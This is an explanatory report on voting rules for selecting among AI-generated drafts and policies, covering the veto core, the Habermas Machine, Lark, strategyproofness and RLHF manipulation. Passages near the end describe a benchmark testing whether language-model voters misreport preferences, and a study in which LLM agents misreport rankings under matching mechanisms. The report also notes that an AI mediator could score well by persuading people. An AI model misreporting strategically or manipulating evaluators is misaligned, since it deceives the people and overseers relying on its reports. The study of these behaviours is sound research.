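In this space, a stakeholder usually has no second-best policy, because a mixture of their favourite and any policy they like less ranks between the two. The lexicographic rule therefore can't use anything beyond first places, but other rules still work. In *α-approval*, a stakeholder approves every policy that they prefer to at least a share α of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. For each policy, the Borda count adds up the shares of policies that the stakeholders rank below it. Lowering α until a majority approves the same policy would give a version of the Bucklin rule, and lowering it until some policy has everyone's approval gives what Alamdari and colleagues call the max-quantile rule,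 which is fallback bargaining in a new setting.

Suppose a policy sets how much floodwater goes down each of three streets, and one stakeholder lives on each street and wants as little water there as possible. The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is the policy that sends all the water down one street. The max-quantile choice is to split the water equally. Each resident then prefers the chosen policy to 4/9 of the triangle, and no other policy gives all three residents a share that large. Borda maximizes the sum of these shares, so it sends all the water down one street. The two dry residents then have shares of 1 and the flooded one has 0, for a total of 2, compared with 1.33 for the equal split.

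Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every stakeholder a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. This guarantee is much better than the one unanimity gives for a short list, where the count can go down to last places. It holds because the solid's centre is itself a policy, and any flat cut through the centre leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Nothing similar holds for text, because there is usually no statement that is the average of two others.

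Volume also depends on how the developer lists the actions. Suppose two gates lead to the third street and the developer lists each gate as a separate action. A random policy then sends half the water there on average, so even a fairly large amount looks good by comparison. The max-quantile rule therefore sends about 53 per cent of the water to the third street instead of 33 per cent. The duplicate action changes the plan just as A2 changed the rankings, so the developer should check the list of actions for duplicates before measuring anything.

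### What the policy experiments found

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated system that monitors five warehouses. Each warehouse can be normal, at risk or having an incident, and the system can inspect at most one at a time. In one version, five stakeholders each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten stakeholders each care about a random selection of them. They estimated shares from 500,000 random policies. They also compared the rules with two that use the rewards directly, one maximising their total and the other putting the worst-off stakeholder first.

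The table shows two measures of the result, with each stakeholder's return rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. The geometric mean of the returns is close to 0 if anyone gets almost nothing.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Geometric mean, 5 | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Geometric mean, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
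| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 80% approval | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The rules based on shares did much better than the two based on rewards, partly because of how the researchers set up the test. They gave each stakeholder's penalties a random scale, which could differ by a factor of 40 among ten people, and removed those scales before measuring the results. If the scales had reflected real differences in what people had at stake, it would have been reasonable for a rule to take them into account.

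Borda's good result is surprising after the flood example. The method Alamdari and colleagues describe for calculating it searches only among policies that give each stakeholder at least that person's most common level of return. This minimum, which is not part of Borda itself, may explain some of the fairness.

Sampling the random policies and calculating their returns took up to two hours per test case, even with 20 parallel processes. With ten stakeholders, each rule then took less than ten minutes. In general, finding the policy with the most approvals is computationally hard when α is above 7/8. Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need further work to go beyond thousands of stakeholders, situations and actions.

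### Common ground among unlisted statements

A system can sample statements even though they have no volume. The veto core lets a group block options in proportion to its size, and Chooi and colleagues use sampling to extend it to a set of statements that may be infinite. They need only a generator that produces statements at random and a way to ask people about their preferences.

A group T blocks a statement if there is a set S of statements that everyone in T prefers to it, and

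probability of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

Here n is the number of people, the probability of S is how often the generator produces a statement in S, and ε is a margin that makes blocking harder. A statement's *critical epsilon* is the smallest margin at which no group can block it. It equals the largest possible sum of a group's share of the people and the probability of the statements that the whole group prefers to the one being judged, minus 1. If the result is negative, the critical epsilon is 0. A lower value means better common ground by this standard.

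If the generator is equally likely to produce each of the outputs in the example, the values are:

| Output | Group with the strongest case | What they prefer | Critical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 11 | B, C, D | 0.30 |
| B | no group can block it | – | 0 |
| C | no group can block it | – | 0 |
| D | 9 of 11 | B, C | 0.32 |

With infinitely many statements, every statement can be blocked when the margin is 0, for instance if everyone prefers longer statements and there is always a longer one. Chooi and colleagues prove that for any positive margin ε, unblocked statements make up at least a fraction ε of the generator's output.

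By design, this standard does not follow independence of clones. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Suppose it produces 99 neutral statements and one insult, and people see the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze's method selects it, because 99 clones count for no more than one. Under the veto core, any group of more than about 1 per cent of the people who all prefer the neutral statements can block the insult.

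The example is persuasive, but counting repetitions can also exclude a good output. In the earlier case of five equally likely drafts that include A2, the five stakeholders who like A now prefer three of the five drafts to B. They can block B because 5/11 + 3/5 is more than 1, so only C survives, just because someone reworded A. Repetition is informative when it comes from independent draws of a generator that the stakeholders trust, but not when a developer asks for another version of the same draft.

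### How many drafts and how many questions

Chooi and colleagues find a statement with a short procedure:

1. Draw a number of statements from the generator.
2. Pick a person at random and ask which of the remaining statements they like least.
3. Remove that statement, and repeat with another random person until one is left.

If the system drew exactly A, B, C and D, three random stakeholders would each remove one. B would survive 46 per cent of the time, C 43 per cent, A 9 per cent and D 2 per cent. Three answers are too few to be reliable, but more drafts bring more questions, and the result improves. For the survivor to have a critical epsilon of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

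(8/ε²) × ln[(32/(ε²δ)) × ln(32/(ε²δ))]

statements. The number doesn't depend on how many people there are or on what the generator is like, which makes the method attractive for a whole country. But it is large. For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions.

Drawing a statement that expresses common ground takes far fewer draws than identifying which statement does. With the same margin and confidence, 30 draws are enough to include a suitable statement, but identifying it can require a number of draws that grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the hardest cases, two statements are almost equally good, and deciding between them is like working out whether a slightly biased coin lands more often on heads or tails. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

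The questions are also hard to answer, because nobody can read thousands of statements to find the worst. People can instead compare two statements at a time, but 10,800 statements would require about 58 million comparisons. At that scale, a model would have to predict people's preferences, which would introduce errors. With a sample of 20 statements, 190 comparisons are enough, and the experiments suggest that such small samples often work well.

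### Tests on simulated voters

For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, play 100 personas from a set of invented Americans. The model wrote one statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The voting rules used only 20 random voters and 20 random statements, but the researchers measured each winner's critical epsilon on the full set. They repeated this 40 times for most topics.

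| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0050 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |

Instant runoff repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first places and passes its votes to each voter's next choice. The veto rule always selects from the veto core of the sample, so its low scores partly follow from its design, although they show that 20 voters and 20 statements can be enough. On all six topics, the statement with the most first places did worse than one picked at random, which is a more informative result. The lexicographic rule always selects from the statements with the most first places, so this result counts against that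 rule if the aim is common ground. The comparison did not include the Bucklin rule.

The rules came out in the same order on four collections of real preferences, including Eurovision votes and rankings gathered for the Habermas Machine, so the pattern is less likely to come only from the simulated voters. But this order is based on one definition of common ground, and nobody asked the people concerned whether they found the winners acceptable.

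The simulated statements were probably easier to agree on than real ones, because the prompt told each persona to write a "bridging statement". When the model had to score all 100 statements at once, it often ranked them in nearly the reverse of the order in which they were presented, with a correlation as strong as −0.99. Chooi and colleagues therefore had it pick the ten most and ten least preferred statements, set those aside, and continue with the rest. A developer who uses predicted rankings for a long list should shuffle the list and check that the ranking stays the same.

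### Letting a language model choose

A developer might skip the vote and ask a language model for the best compromise. Chooi and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, a GPT model selected one of the existing statements. Given the 20 sampled statements on abortion but no information about the voters, it reached an average critical epsilon of 0.0038, better than Borda's. It did worse than Borda on the other five topics.

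Giving the model the voters' rankings often made its choices worse. When it could choose from all 100 statements on abortion, its average was 0.0013 without the rankings and 0.0593 with them, about as bad as a random choice. The rankings made the average worse on five of the six topics. A developer who has rankings should therefore count them with an ordinary algorithm instead of pasting them into a prompt.

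In the second approach, the model wrote a new statement. The table shows the results on abortion for the mixed population and for groups of only conservative or only progressive personas. The last row gives the results for a randomly chosen statement from outside the set.

| What the model received | Mixed voters | Conservatives | Progressives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
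| Topic and 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| No model (random statement) | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |

For mixed voters, the model wrote good compromises, though the veto rule still did better with 0.0008. For conservatives, the model mostly did worse than the random statement, while the veto rule averaged 0.0013. Without information about the voters, the model seems to have produced a middle ground much closer to the progressive personas than to the conservative ones. The gap was far smaller on some other topics, and all the voters were simulated, so this is limited evidence about real conservatives. But it shows why a developer should not assume that a compromise written by a model suits the group in question.

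### What the generator never produces

Critical epsilon compares a statement only with what the generator produces. Suppose the system in the example could write only A and D, each half the time. The five stakeholders who prefer A to D are too few to block D, so D has a critical epsilon of 0 and looks like perfect common ground. But five of the eleven stakeholders find D unacceptable, and all eleven would accept B. No one could learn from the rankings of A and D that B is possible.

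If the generator rarely writes acceptable compromises, more sampling helps. When they make up 1 per cent of its outputs, 20 draws include none 82 per cent of the time, while 300 draws include none only 5 per cent of the time. But if the generator never writes one, more sampling won't help, and the developer can't tell this case from bad luck. Even 300 failures in a row show only that acceptable compromises probably make up less than about 1 per cent of the generator's outputs.

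The choice of generator is therefore part of the decision, and Chooi and colleagues say the generator should be broadly acceptable to the voters. One of their suggestions is to pick a random voter each time and have the model write from that person's point of view, which gives each group a share of the statements in proportion to its size. This prevents the developer's preferences from filling the list, but it doesn't guarantee a compromise. If residents of the three streets each drafted a flood plan, each plan might spare its author's street, and the equal split would never appear. Chooi and colleagues avoided this by asking the model to look for common ground whichever persona it wrote as.

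Unacceptable flags on every draft suggest that the list is missing something. The developer can then invite stakeholders to write a draft themselves. A resident who knows the streets may think of a plan that the model would not have written even in ten thousand attempts.

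## Can stakeholders gain by misreporting their preferences?

So far the stakeholders have reported their preferences honestly, but some of them could do better by misreporting. In the example, the lexicographic rank rule selects A, but the two people who favour D rank A last. If one of them ranks B first instead of D, A and B tie with five first places each, and B wins because it has more second places. That person then gets their second choice instead of their last.

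### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get an output they like better by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that no rule is strategyproof if it meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any set of rankings and always selects one output, without using chance.
- At least three outputs can win, each for some set of rankings.
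- No stakeholder is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

The main rules in earlier sections meet all three conditions once they have a fixed way to break ties. The table shows a successful misreport for four of these rules. In each row, the people who misreport prefer the new winner to the one that would have won if they had reported honestly.

| Rule | Honest winner | Who misreports | What they submit | New winner |
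|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | A | One of the two who favour D | B D C A | B |
| Bucklin | C | All four who favour B | B only | B |
| Borda | B | One of the five who favour A | C A D B | C |
| Schulze | B | All five who favour A | A C D B | C |

The theorem guarantees only that there is some set of rankings with which one person can gain by misreporting. In the example, no single stakeholder can gain under the Bucklin rule or Schulze's method, so stakeholders have to misreport together to benefit. The misreport in the last row is also risky because it moves up D, the only output those five find unacceptable.

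### Listing only a favourite

Under the Bucklin rule, C wins because nine stakeholders rank it in their top two, compared with six for B. If the four who rank B first list only B, C drops to five. B still has six, a majority, so it wins and the four get their first choice instead of their second. All four have to do this, because if only three do, B and C tie at six.

The same trick would hurt the five who favour A. If they listed only A while everyone else was honest, C would have four supporters and B six, so B would win and the five would get their third choice instead of their second. If all eleven listed only a favourite, no output would have a majority, and A would win with the most support, giving the four who favour B their last choice.

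### What happened in Cleveland

In the 1910s, Cleveland, Ohio, began electing its mayors with a version of the Bucklin rule. Voters could mark a first choice, a second choice and any number of other choices. In the 1921 election, 72 per cent of voters marked only a first choice for mayor. Yet seven candidates were running, and the winner finished only 2,500 votes ahead of the sitting mayor, according to Teaching Cleveland (2010), a local history site.

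This shows that people will leave most of a ranking blank when they can, but not why. A ballot with one name looks the same whether the voter was protecting a favourite, had no second choice or saw no point in giving one.

The 1915 election casts some doubt on the idea that voters gradually learned to hide their second choices. It was only the second mayoral election under the rule, and voters marked about a third as many second choices as first choices, so roughly two-thirds of them already gave none. Later choices could still change the result, since Peter Witt led by almost 3,000 first choices but lost to Harry Davis by 2,785 votes once all the choices were counted.

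In instant-runoff elections, a second choice counts only after the first has lost, so it can't hurt the voter's favourite. Otis and Zawora, in *Rate of “Bullet Voting” Depends on Candidate Strength*, report that in the median American election of this type, 68 per cent of voters ranked more than one candidate. So about a third named only one, even though they lacked the reason the Bucklin rule gives voters to do so. In 73 per cent of the 196 elections studied, the winner's supporters were more likely than other voters to rank only one candidate, perhaps because they expected to win anyway. The paper also describes Australian research in which 72 per cent of Labor voters ranked only one candidate when their party recommended it, but far fewer did when the party recommended ranking more.

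FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting, blames tactical voting for the low use of second choices under the Bucklin rule. In 16 Alabama primaries between 1916 and 1930, an average of 13 per cent of voters gave a second choice. But second choices changed the winner in only one of those primaries, so voters could reasonably have thought them pointless.

The much higher rates of single-choice ballots under the Bucklin rule suggest that some voters were protecting their favourites. However, the elections being compared took place about a century apart, with different ballots and candidates. A developer could get better evidence by telling a random half of the stakeholders that later choices can count against their favourite and the other half that they can't, then comparing how many outputs each half ranks.

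### False unacceptable flags

Flagging an output as unacceptable can hurt its chances more than ranking it low, because flags can remove it altogether. Suppose a developer first removes every output that most stakeholders flag, then applies the lexicographic rule to the rest. If stakeholders flag honestly, only A is removed and C wins among the remaining outputs, as an earlier section showed.

Suppose the four who favour B keep their rankings the same but flag C, even though they could live with it. Only two people honestly reject C, but the four false flags reduce the number who accept it from nine to five. The threshold then removes C, and B beats D by nine first places to two.

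This can also backfire. If everyone flags every output except their favourite, no output has majority support, so the filter removes all four, even though all eleven stakeholders would have accepted B.

### Remedies and their costs

Suppose each stakeholder may flag only one output for removal. If everyone flags the output they like least, the filter again removes only A, and C wins. If the four who favour B flag C instead, A no longer gets enough flags to be removed. A then wins with five first places, whether or not C survives, and the four get their last choice. The limit disadvantages honest people with more than one objection, such as the two who reject both C and A, because they can flag only one.

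The veto core, which gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size, also makes it harder to gain by lying. Falsely flagging C is not enough for the four, because the six people who then reject C agree on only one better output, B. The four would also have to rank C last, for instance by reporting B D A C. They could then block C alone, leaving only B. The approval-weighted version is easier to abuse, because each false flag adds an objector and removes a supporter. Three false flags are enough to remove C, even if the rankings are honest. This weakens the case for preferring the approval-weighted version when stakeholders have strong reasons to lie.

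A developer can require stakeholders to explain their flags, as OpenAI's participants had to, and ignore any flag without an explanation. This helps to separate objections such as "the plan floods my house" from preferences such as "I prefer B". But somebody has to judge the reasons, and that person gains power over the result. People who write well have an advantage, and anyone can use a language model to write a plausible objection in seconds. Reasons are most useful when someone can check them, for example against a map of the flood plan.

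If everyone has to rank all four outputs, the four who favour B can't withhold their second places. However they assign them, some other output reaches at least six supporters, so B's supporters can at best get a tie. But the two who favour D can still change the Bucklin winner by both ranking B first, which gives B a majority of first places. FairVote adds that a compulsory second choice encourages people to name an option with no chance of winning. It also forces people who have no second choice to invent one.

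The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use chance. One such rule picks a stakeholder at random and returns their favourite output, so nobody can gain by naming a different one. It is the only strategyproof rule that treats all stakeholders alike and always returns an output if everyone ranks it first. In the example, it selects A 45 per cent of the time, although six people reject A, and it never selects C. Gibbard thought it left too much to chance.

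Alternatively, the system can draw two outputs at random and hold a majority vote between them. Stakeholders always do best by voting honestly when there are only two options. B would win half the time, C a third of the time, D a sixth of the time and A never. This seems a better lottery for the eleven stakeholders, but it works poorly for long lists, because with a hundred drafts any given draft has only a 2 per cent chance of being in the vote.

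When the outputs lie on a line, as in the example, the system can ask stakeholders only for their favourites and select the middle stakeholder's favourite, which here is B. A stakeholder on one side can't gain by lying, because a false answer either leaves the middle where it is or moves it further from their own favourite. However, few sets of AI answers will differ in only one way.

The four who favour B needed to know that C was ahead and that two other people ranked B second. A developer can keep rankings secret until the count, or add decoy drafts that the system will not select, so that stakeholders don't know which candidates are real. But people then spend time reading decoys, can't check the process until afterwards, and have less opportunity to talk to each other and find a compromise. Secrecy also does little to prevent simple tactics such as listing only a favourite.

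How much secrecy helps probably depends on the voting rule. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to gain by misreporting preferences with limited information. This was comparatively easy to learn under the Borda count and hard under instant runoff. This result is taken from the summary in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test for language models.

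### Testing language models as voters

Stakeholders may soon ask AI agents to rank outputs for them. An agent could work out a profitable misreport that its user would never have noticed, or it could attempt one and get the count wrong. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues can tell these apart. In each test election, a language model is one of five voters. Its prompt sets out its true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. The scoring program then does the following:

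1. It finds the winner if the model votes honestly.
2. It tries every ballot the model could submit and records each winner.
3. It marks a ballot as profitable if the model's true ranking puts the new winner above the honest one.
4. It checks whether the model's actual ballot is profitable and whether any other ballot would have done better.

The elections are small enough to check every possible report. Five candidates allow 120 rankings, or 32 sets of candidates to approve. For one of the two stakeholders who favour D, the same check under the lexicographic rule would try 24 rankings and find that the six that put B first give that stakeholder a better result.

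The 600 elections have three, four or five candidates, and each voter's true ranking is random. They cover five rules: plurality (a count of first places), the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and the Copeland rule (a count of head-to-head victories). They don't cover the Bucklin rule or the full lexicographic rule.

Each model would vote in every election under four prompts: an instruction to vote according to its true preferences, an instruction to get the best winner it can, a reminder that honest voting is important, and an instruction to act as an expert in voting theory. Four models would give 9,600 answers in total.

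The paper doesn't name the four models or give results for any language model, so how often they find profitable misreports remains unknown. Nor does it measure how often such opportunities arise, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues deliberately chose 300 elections with a profitable misreport and 300 without one. What they do report is how well a voter would do by picking valid ballots at random in the 300 elections where a profitable misreport exists:

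| Rule | Random ballots that are profitable | Average gain from the best ballot, in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| All five | 22.0% | 1.26 |

A model that succeeds 22 per cent of the time would therefore be no better than chance. These figures are also a poor guide to which rule is safest, because random ballots succeed most often under instant runoff, which was hard for the neural networks to manipulate when they had little information.

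The benchmark treats every ballot that differs from the true ranking as an attempt to manipulate, even when only first places are counted and the order of the other candidates has no effect. A model that accidentally swapped its last two candidates would therefore look dishonest. The benchmark would be better if it separately recorded whether the change could have affected any result.

There is some evidence that language models can misreport successfully in a related task. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that ranked possible partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places from first choices before it considers second choices, agents that misreported got partners they liked better. Under a more complicated method called EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even when the preferences should have allowed a successful misreport. The results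 do not show whether the agents misunderstood the rules or devised overly clever strategies that backfired. The agents also had full information about everyone's preferences, which most stakeholders' agents would lack.

### From the ballot to the data

Stakeholders have no ballot to falsify when a system uses predicted rankings, but if it learns their preferences from earlier answers, they can falsify those. They usually give these answers before the outputs exist, which makes it hard to target a particular output. But one set of false answers can affect every later decision, and it can also change the predictions for similar people who never answered.

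Suppose a model averages the weights that eleven stakeholders give to protecting a river. Ten of them give it a weight of 4 and the eleventh gives it 10, so the average of their honest answers is about 4.5. If the eleventh reports a weight of 70 instead, the average becomes 10, which is what that person wanted. The median would be 4 in both cases.

People who only compare pairs of responses can exaggerate too. In the Bradley–Terry model, consistent choices imply a strong preference, so someone who slightly prefers river protection can appear to prefer it strongly by choosing it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers the limiting case in which people can change which response they choose but not how strong their preference appears. Training then approaches a strategyproof rule in which each issue is voted on separately. Real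 choices are less consistent than in this limiting case, which leaves room to exaggerate.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing training methods for groups with different preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a person can gain by giving false comparisons to steer the trained system. With one of these methods, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, that person pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

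They also proved that preventing misreporting completely can greatly reduce the total benefit to stakeholders. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method for k people can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or one-eleventh for eleven people. The proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either let one person decide or choose between two fixed options.

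Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim for a method that leaves people little to gain by lying. The method estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the system that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Under their assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks as people answer more questions, roughly halving when the number of answers quadruples. One assumption is that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently. That may be reasonable for some control systems, but a written answer usually can't become much more detailed without also becoming longer.

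Developers can also measure the incentive to lie. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a measure called *regret*, which automated auction designers already use:

regret = value of the best result from any false report − value of the result from an honest report

When a stakeholder ranks four outputs, a program can calculate exactly how much they could gain by misreporting by trying all 24 possible rankings. When a model is trained on hundreds of answers, the program has to search for misreports that benefit a stakeholder and may miss the best ones. An and Du warn that a system can therefore look safe during training but fail against someone who searches harder.

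## How have ranking schemes been tested on AI outputs?

Whether a voting rule succeeds depends on what a test measures. For the eleven stakeholders, different measures favour different outputs:

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders who get their first choice | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stakeholders who get their first or second choice | 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Rank for the worst-off group | 4th | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
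| Stakeholders who accept it | 5 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Other outputs that a majority prefers | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row counts violations of a principle, namely that the system should not return an output if a majority prefers another.

Some of these measures can't be used to compare rules fairly. The lexicographic rank rule always selects an output with the most first places, so a high score for that rule in the first row shows only that the program counted correctly. Researchers can also measure accuracy, but only if there is a right answer. If the outputs were four solutions to an equation and only D was correct, D would be the best choice even though only two people ranked it first.

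### The Habermas Machine

The main experiment with people is on the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for groups to agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Chooi and colleagues give the number of drafts at each stage:

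1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and Schulze's method picks a winner.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winners. The members rank these four themselves, and Schulze's method picks one.
5. The members criticise the chosen statement, the system writes revised versions, and the members rank those. Finally, they say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

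The members therefore see only four of the 64 drafts, and predictions eliminate the other 60. If the second model mispredicts one member's ranking, that person may never see the draft they would have liked best. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, most of them recruited through an online platform. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent.

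The machine's statements had a modest advantage over those written by amateurs. They were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate group of 155 outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

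Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn and report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. That supports choosing among many drafts by predicted rankings, but it doesn't show that Schulze's method is better for this than the Bucklin rule or the Borda count. The team chose Schulze's method because near-identical drafts can't split the vote under it.

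### Agreement and minorities

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. These results are useful evidence about deliberation, but they measure changes of mind rather than how well an output satisfies the preferences people already had. A system could therefore score well by persuading people to like its statement.

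To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers turned each text into a list of numbers and estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The criticism stage raised the weight of their opinions from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones.

Chooi and colleagues object that this result holds only on average. Schulze's method will override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, so the average could be fair even if the minority got nothing in some groups. Chooi and colleagues would select from the veto core instead. Their objection matters to anyone who wants a guarantee for each decision. The researchers have published their data, so others could count how often a participant got their last choice.

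### Replications and criticism

The 2024 study included a replication with 200 people selected to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions they discussed nine questions on topics including immigration and Brexit, and they endorsed the statements about as much as the earlier groups had. No independent team seems to have replicated the study with people yet.

Even if the results are replicated, they may depend on who agrees to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. That study didn't test AI statements. But everyone in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so people who object to this may have stayed away, which would make acceptance look higher than it is.

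Other critics question the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never treated consensus as the purpose of deliberation, so a system that aims for maximum agreement may work against the process it is named after. Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share all its views. Both points make endorsement harder to interpret, since the same rating can mean "I agree" or "this is a fair summary".

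All these results come from groups of about five people. Tessler and colleagues worry that in much larger groups, maximising endorsement could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in stages.

The staged method would be easier to check, but it can change which statement wins. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three and choose between two statements. The first wins two to one at two tables and loses three to none at the third, so it wins at most of the tables even though five of the nine people prefer the other. A test of the staged method should therefore also count everyone's preferences together.

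### Lark and its simulated stakeholders

Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, present a system that comes closer to choosing a plan for several stakeholders. Lark generates strategies for a problem, such as where to build infrastructure, and improves them over several rounds. In each round, a language model plays the stakeholders and ranks the strategies. Lark then gives each strategy a weighted Borda score:

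score of x = sum over stakeholders of wⱼ × (k − rank of x for stakeholder j)

Here k is the number of strategies and wⱼ is stakeholder j's influence, with the weights adding up to 1. If everyone has equal weight, this is the ordinary Borda count, which selects B in the example, and the five stakeholders who favour A have 45 per cent of the weight. If their share rose to just over 50 per cent, C would overtake B, so whoever sets the weights may also decide the result.

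Lark also reduces the score of a strategy that exceeds a target length. Suppose the penalty is half a per cent for every per cent over the target. If B were 10 per cent too long, its 21 points would fall to 19.95 and C would win with 20, although no stakeholder had mentioned length. A developer who wants short plans should tell the stakeholders so that they can consider length when ranking.

Tanugula and colleagues tested Lark on 30 invented problems in six areas, including public policy, product planning and clinical decisions. They compared it with nine language models and with four versions of Lark that each lacked one component. A language model scored the results on five criteria worth ten points each: coverage of stakeholders' concerns, feasibility, detail, respect for constraints, and clarity.

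| System | Average score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Lark | 29.4 |
| o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27.9 |
| Lark with averaging instead of Borda | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the model on which Lark runs | 23.7 |

Lark scored much higher than the model it runs on, but its leads over o3 and Qwen3 were not statistically significant. Replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered the score by 2.4 points, which was significant. This is the most relevant result for choosing a rule, but it compares Borda only with averaging. Just one of the five headings concerned stakeholders, so the difference could have come from better detail or clearer writing.

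No people ranked the strategies or judged the results. Tanugula and colleagues call the work preliminary and plan to validate it on real cases. They wrongly describe the Borda step as robust to strategic manipulation. A single false ranking can change the Borda winner in the example.

Simulated stakeholders may agree too readily. If they do, most voting rules will select the same output, and a test will understate how much the choice of rule matters. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compares groups of models with the human groups they imitate. The comparison is difficult because people sometimes stop taking part, which leaves an old answer on record, whereas every model has to give a final answer. The main comparison therefore uses only groups in which every person posted at least one message.

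### Voting among language-model agents

Researchers have compared more rules in experiments where language models vote. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, reviewed 52 systems in which several AI agents work together and found that most either let one agent decide or counted only first choices.

They then had ten copies of the same model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions, and combined the rankings under different rules. They did this with eight models on three benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, the harder MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The table averages their published accuracies over the eight models.

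| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent picked at random | 64.4% | 35.1% | 80.9% |
| Most first places | 66.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Bucklin | 66.5% | 36.3% | 82.2% |
| Borda | 66.4% | 36.5% | 82.1% |
| Instant runoff | 66.5% | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Narrowest worst defeat | 66.4% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Ranked pairs | 66.5% | 36.5% | 82.4% |

Ranked pairs is another rule based on head-to-head majorities. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle.

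Voting improved accuracy by one to two percentage points on average, but the choice of rule made almost no difference. This makes sense because copies of one model tend to agree. When more than half the agents rank the same answer first, every voting rule in the table except Borda must select it, so those rules can disagree only on the remaining questions.

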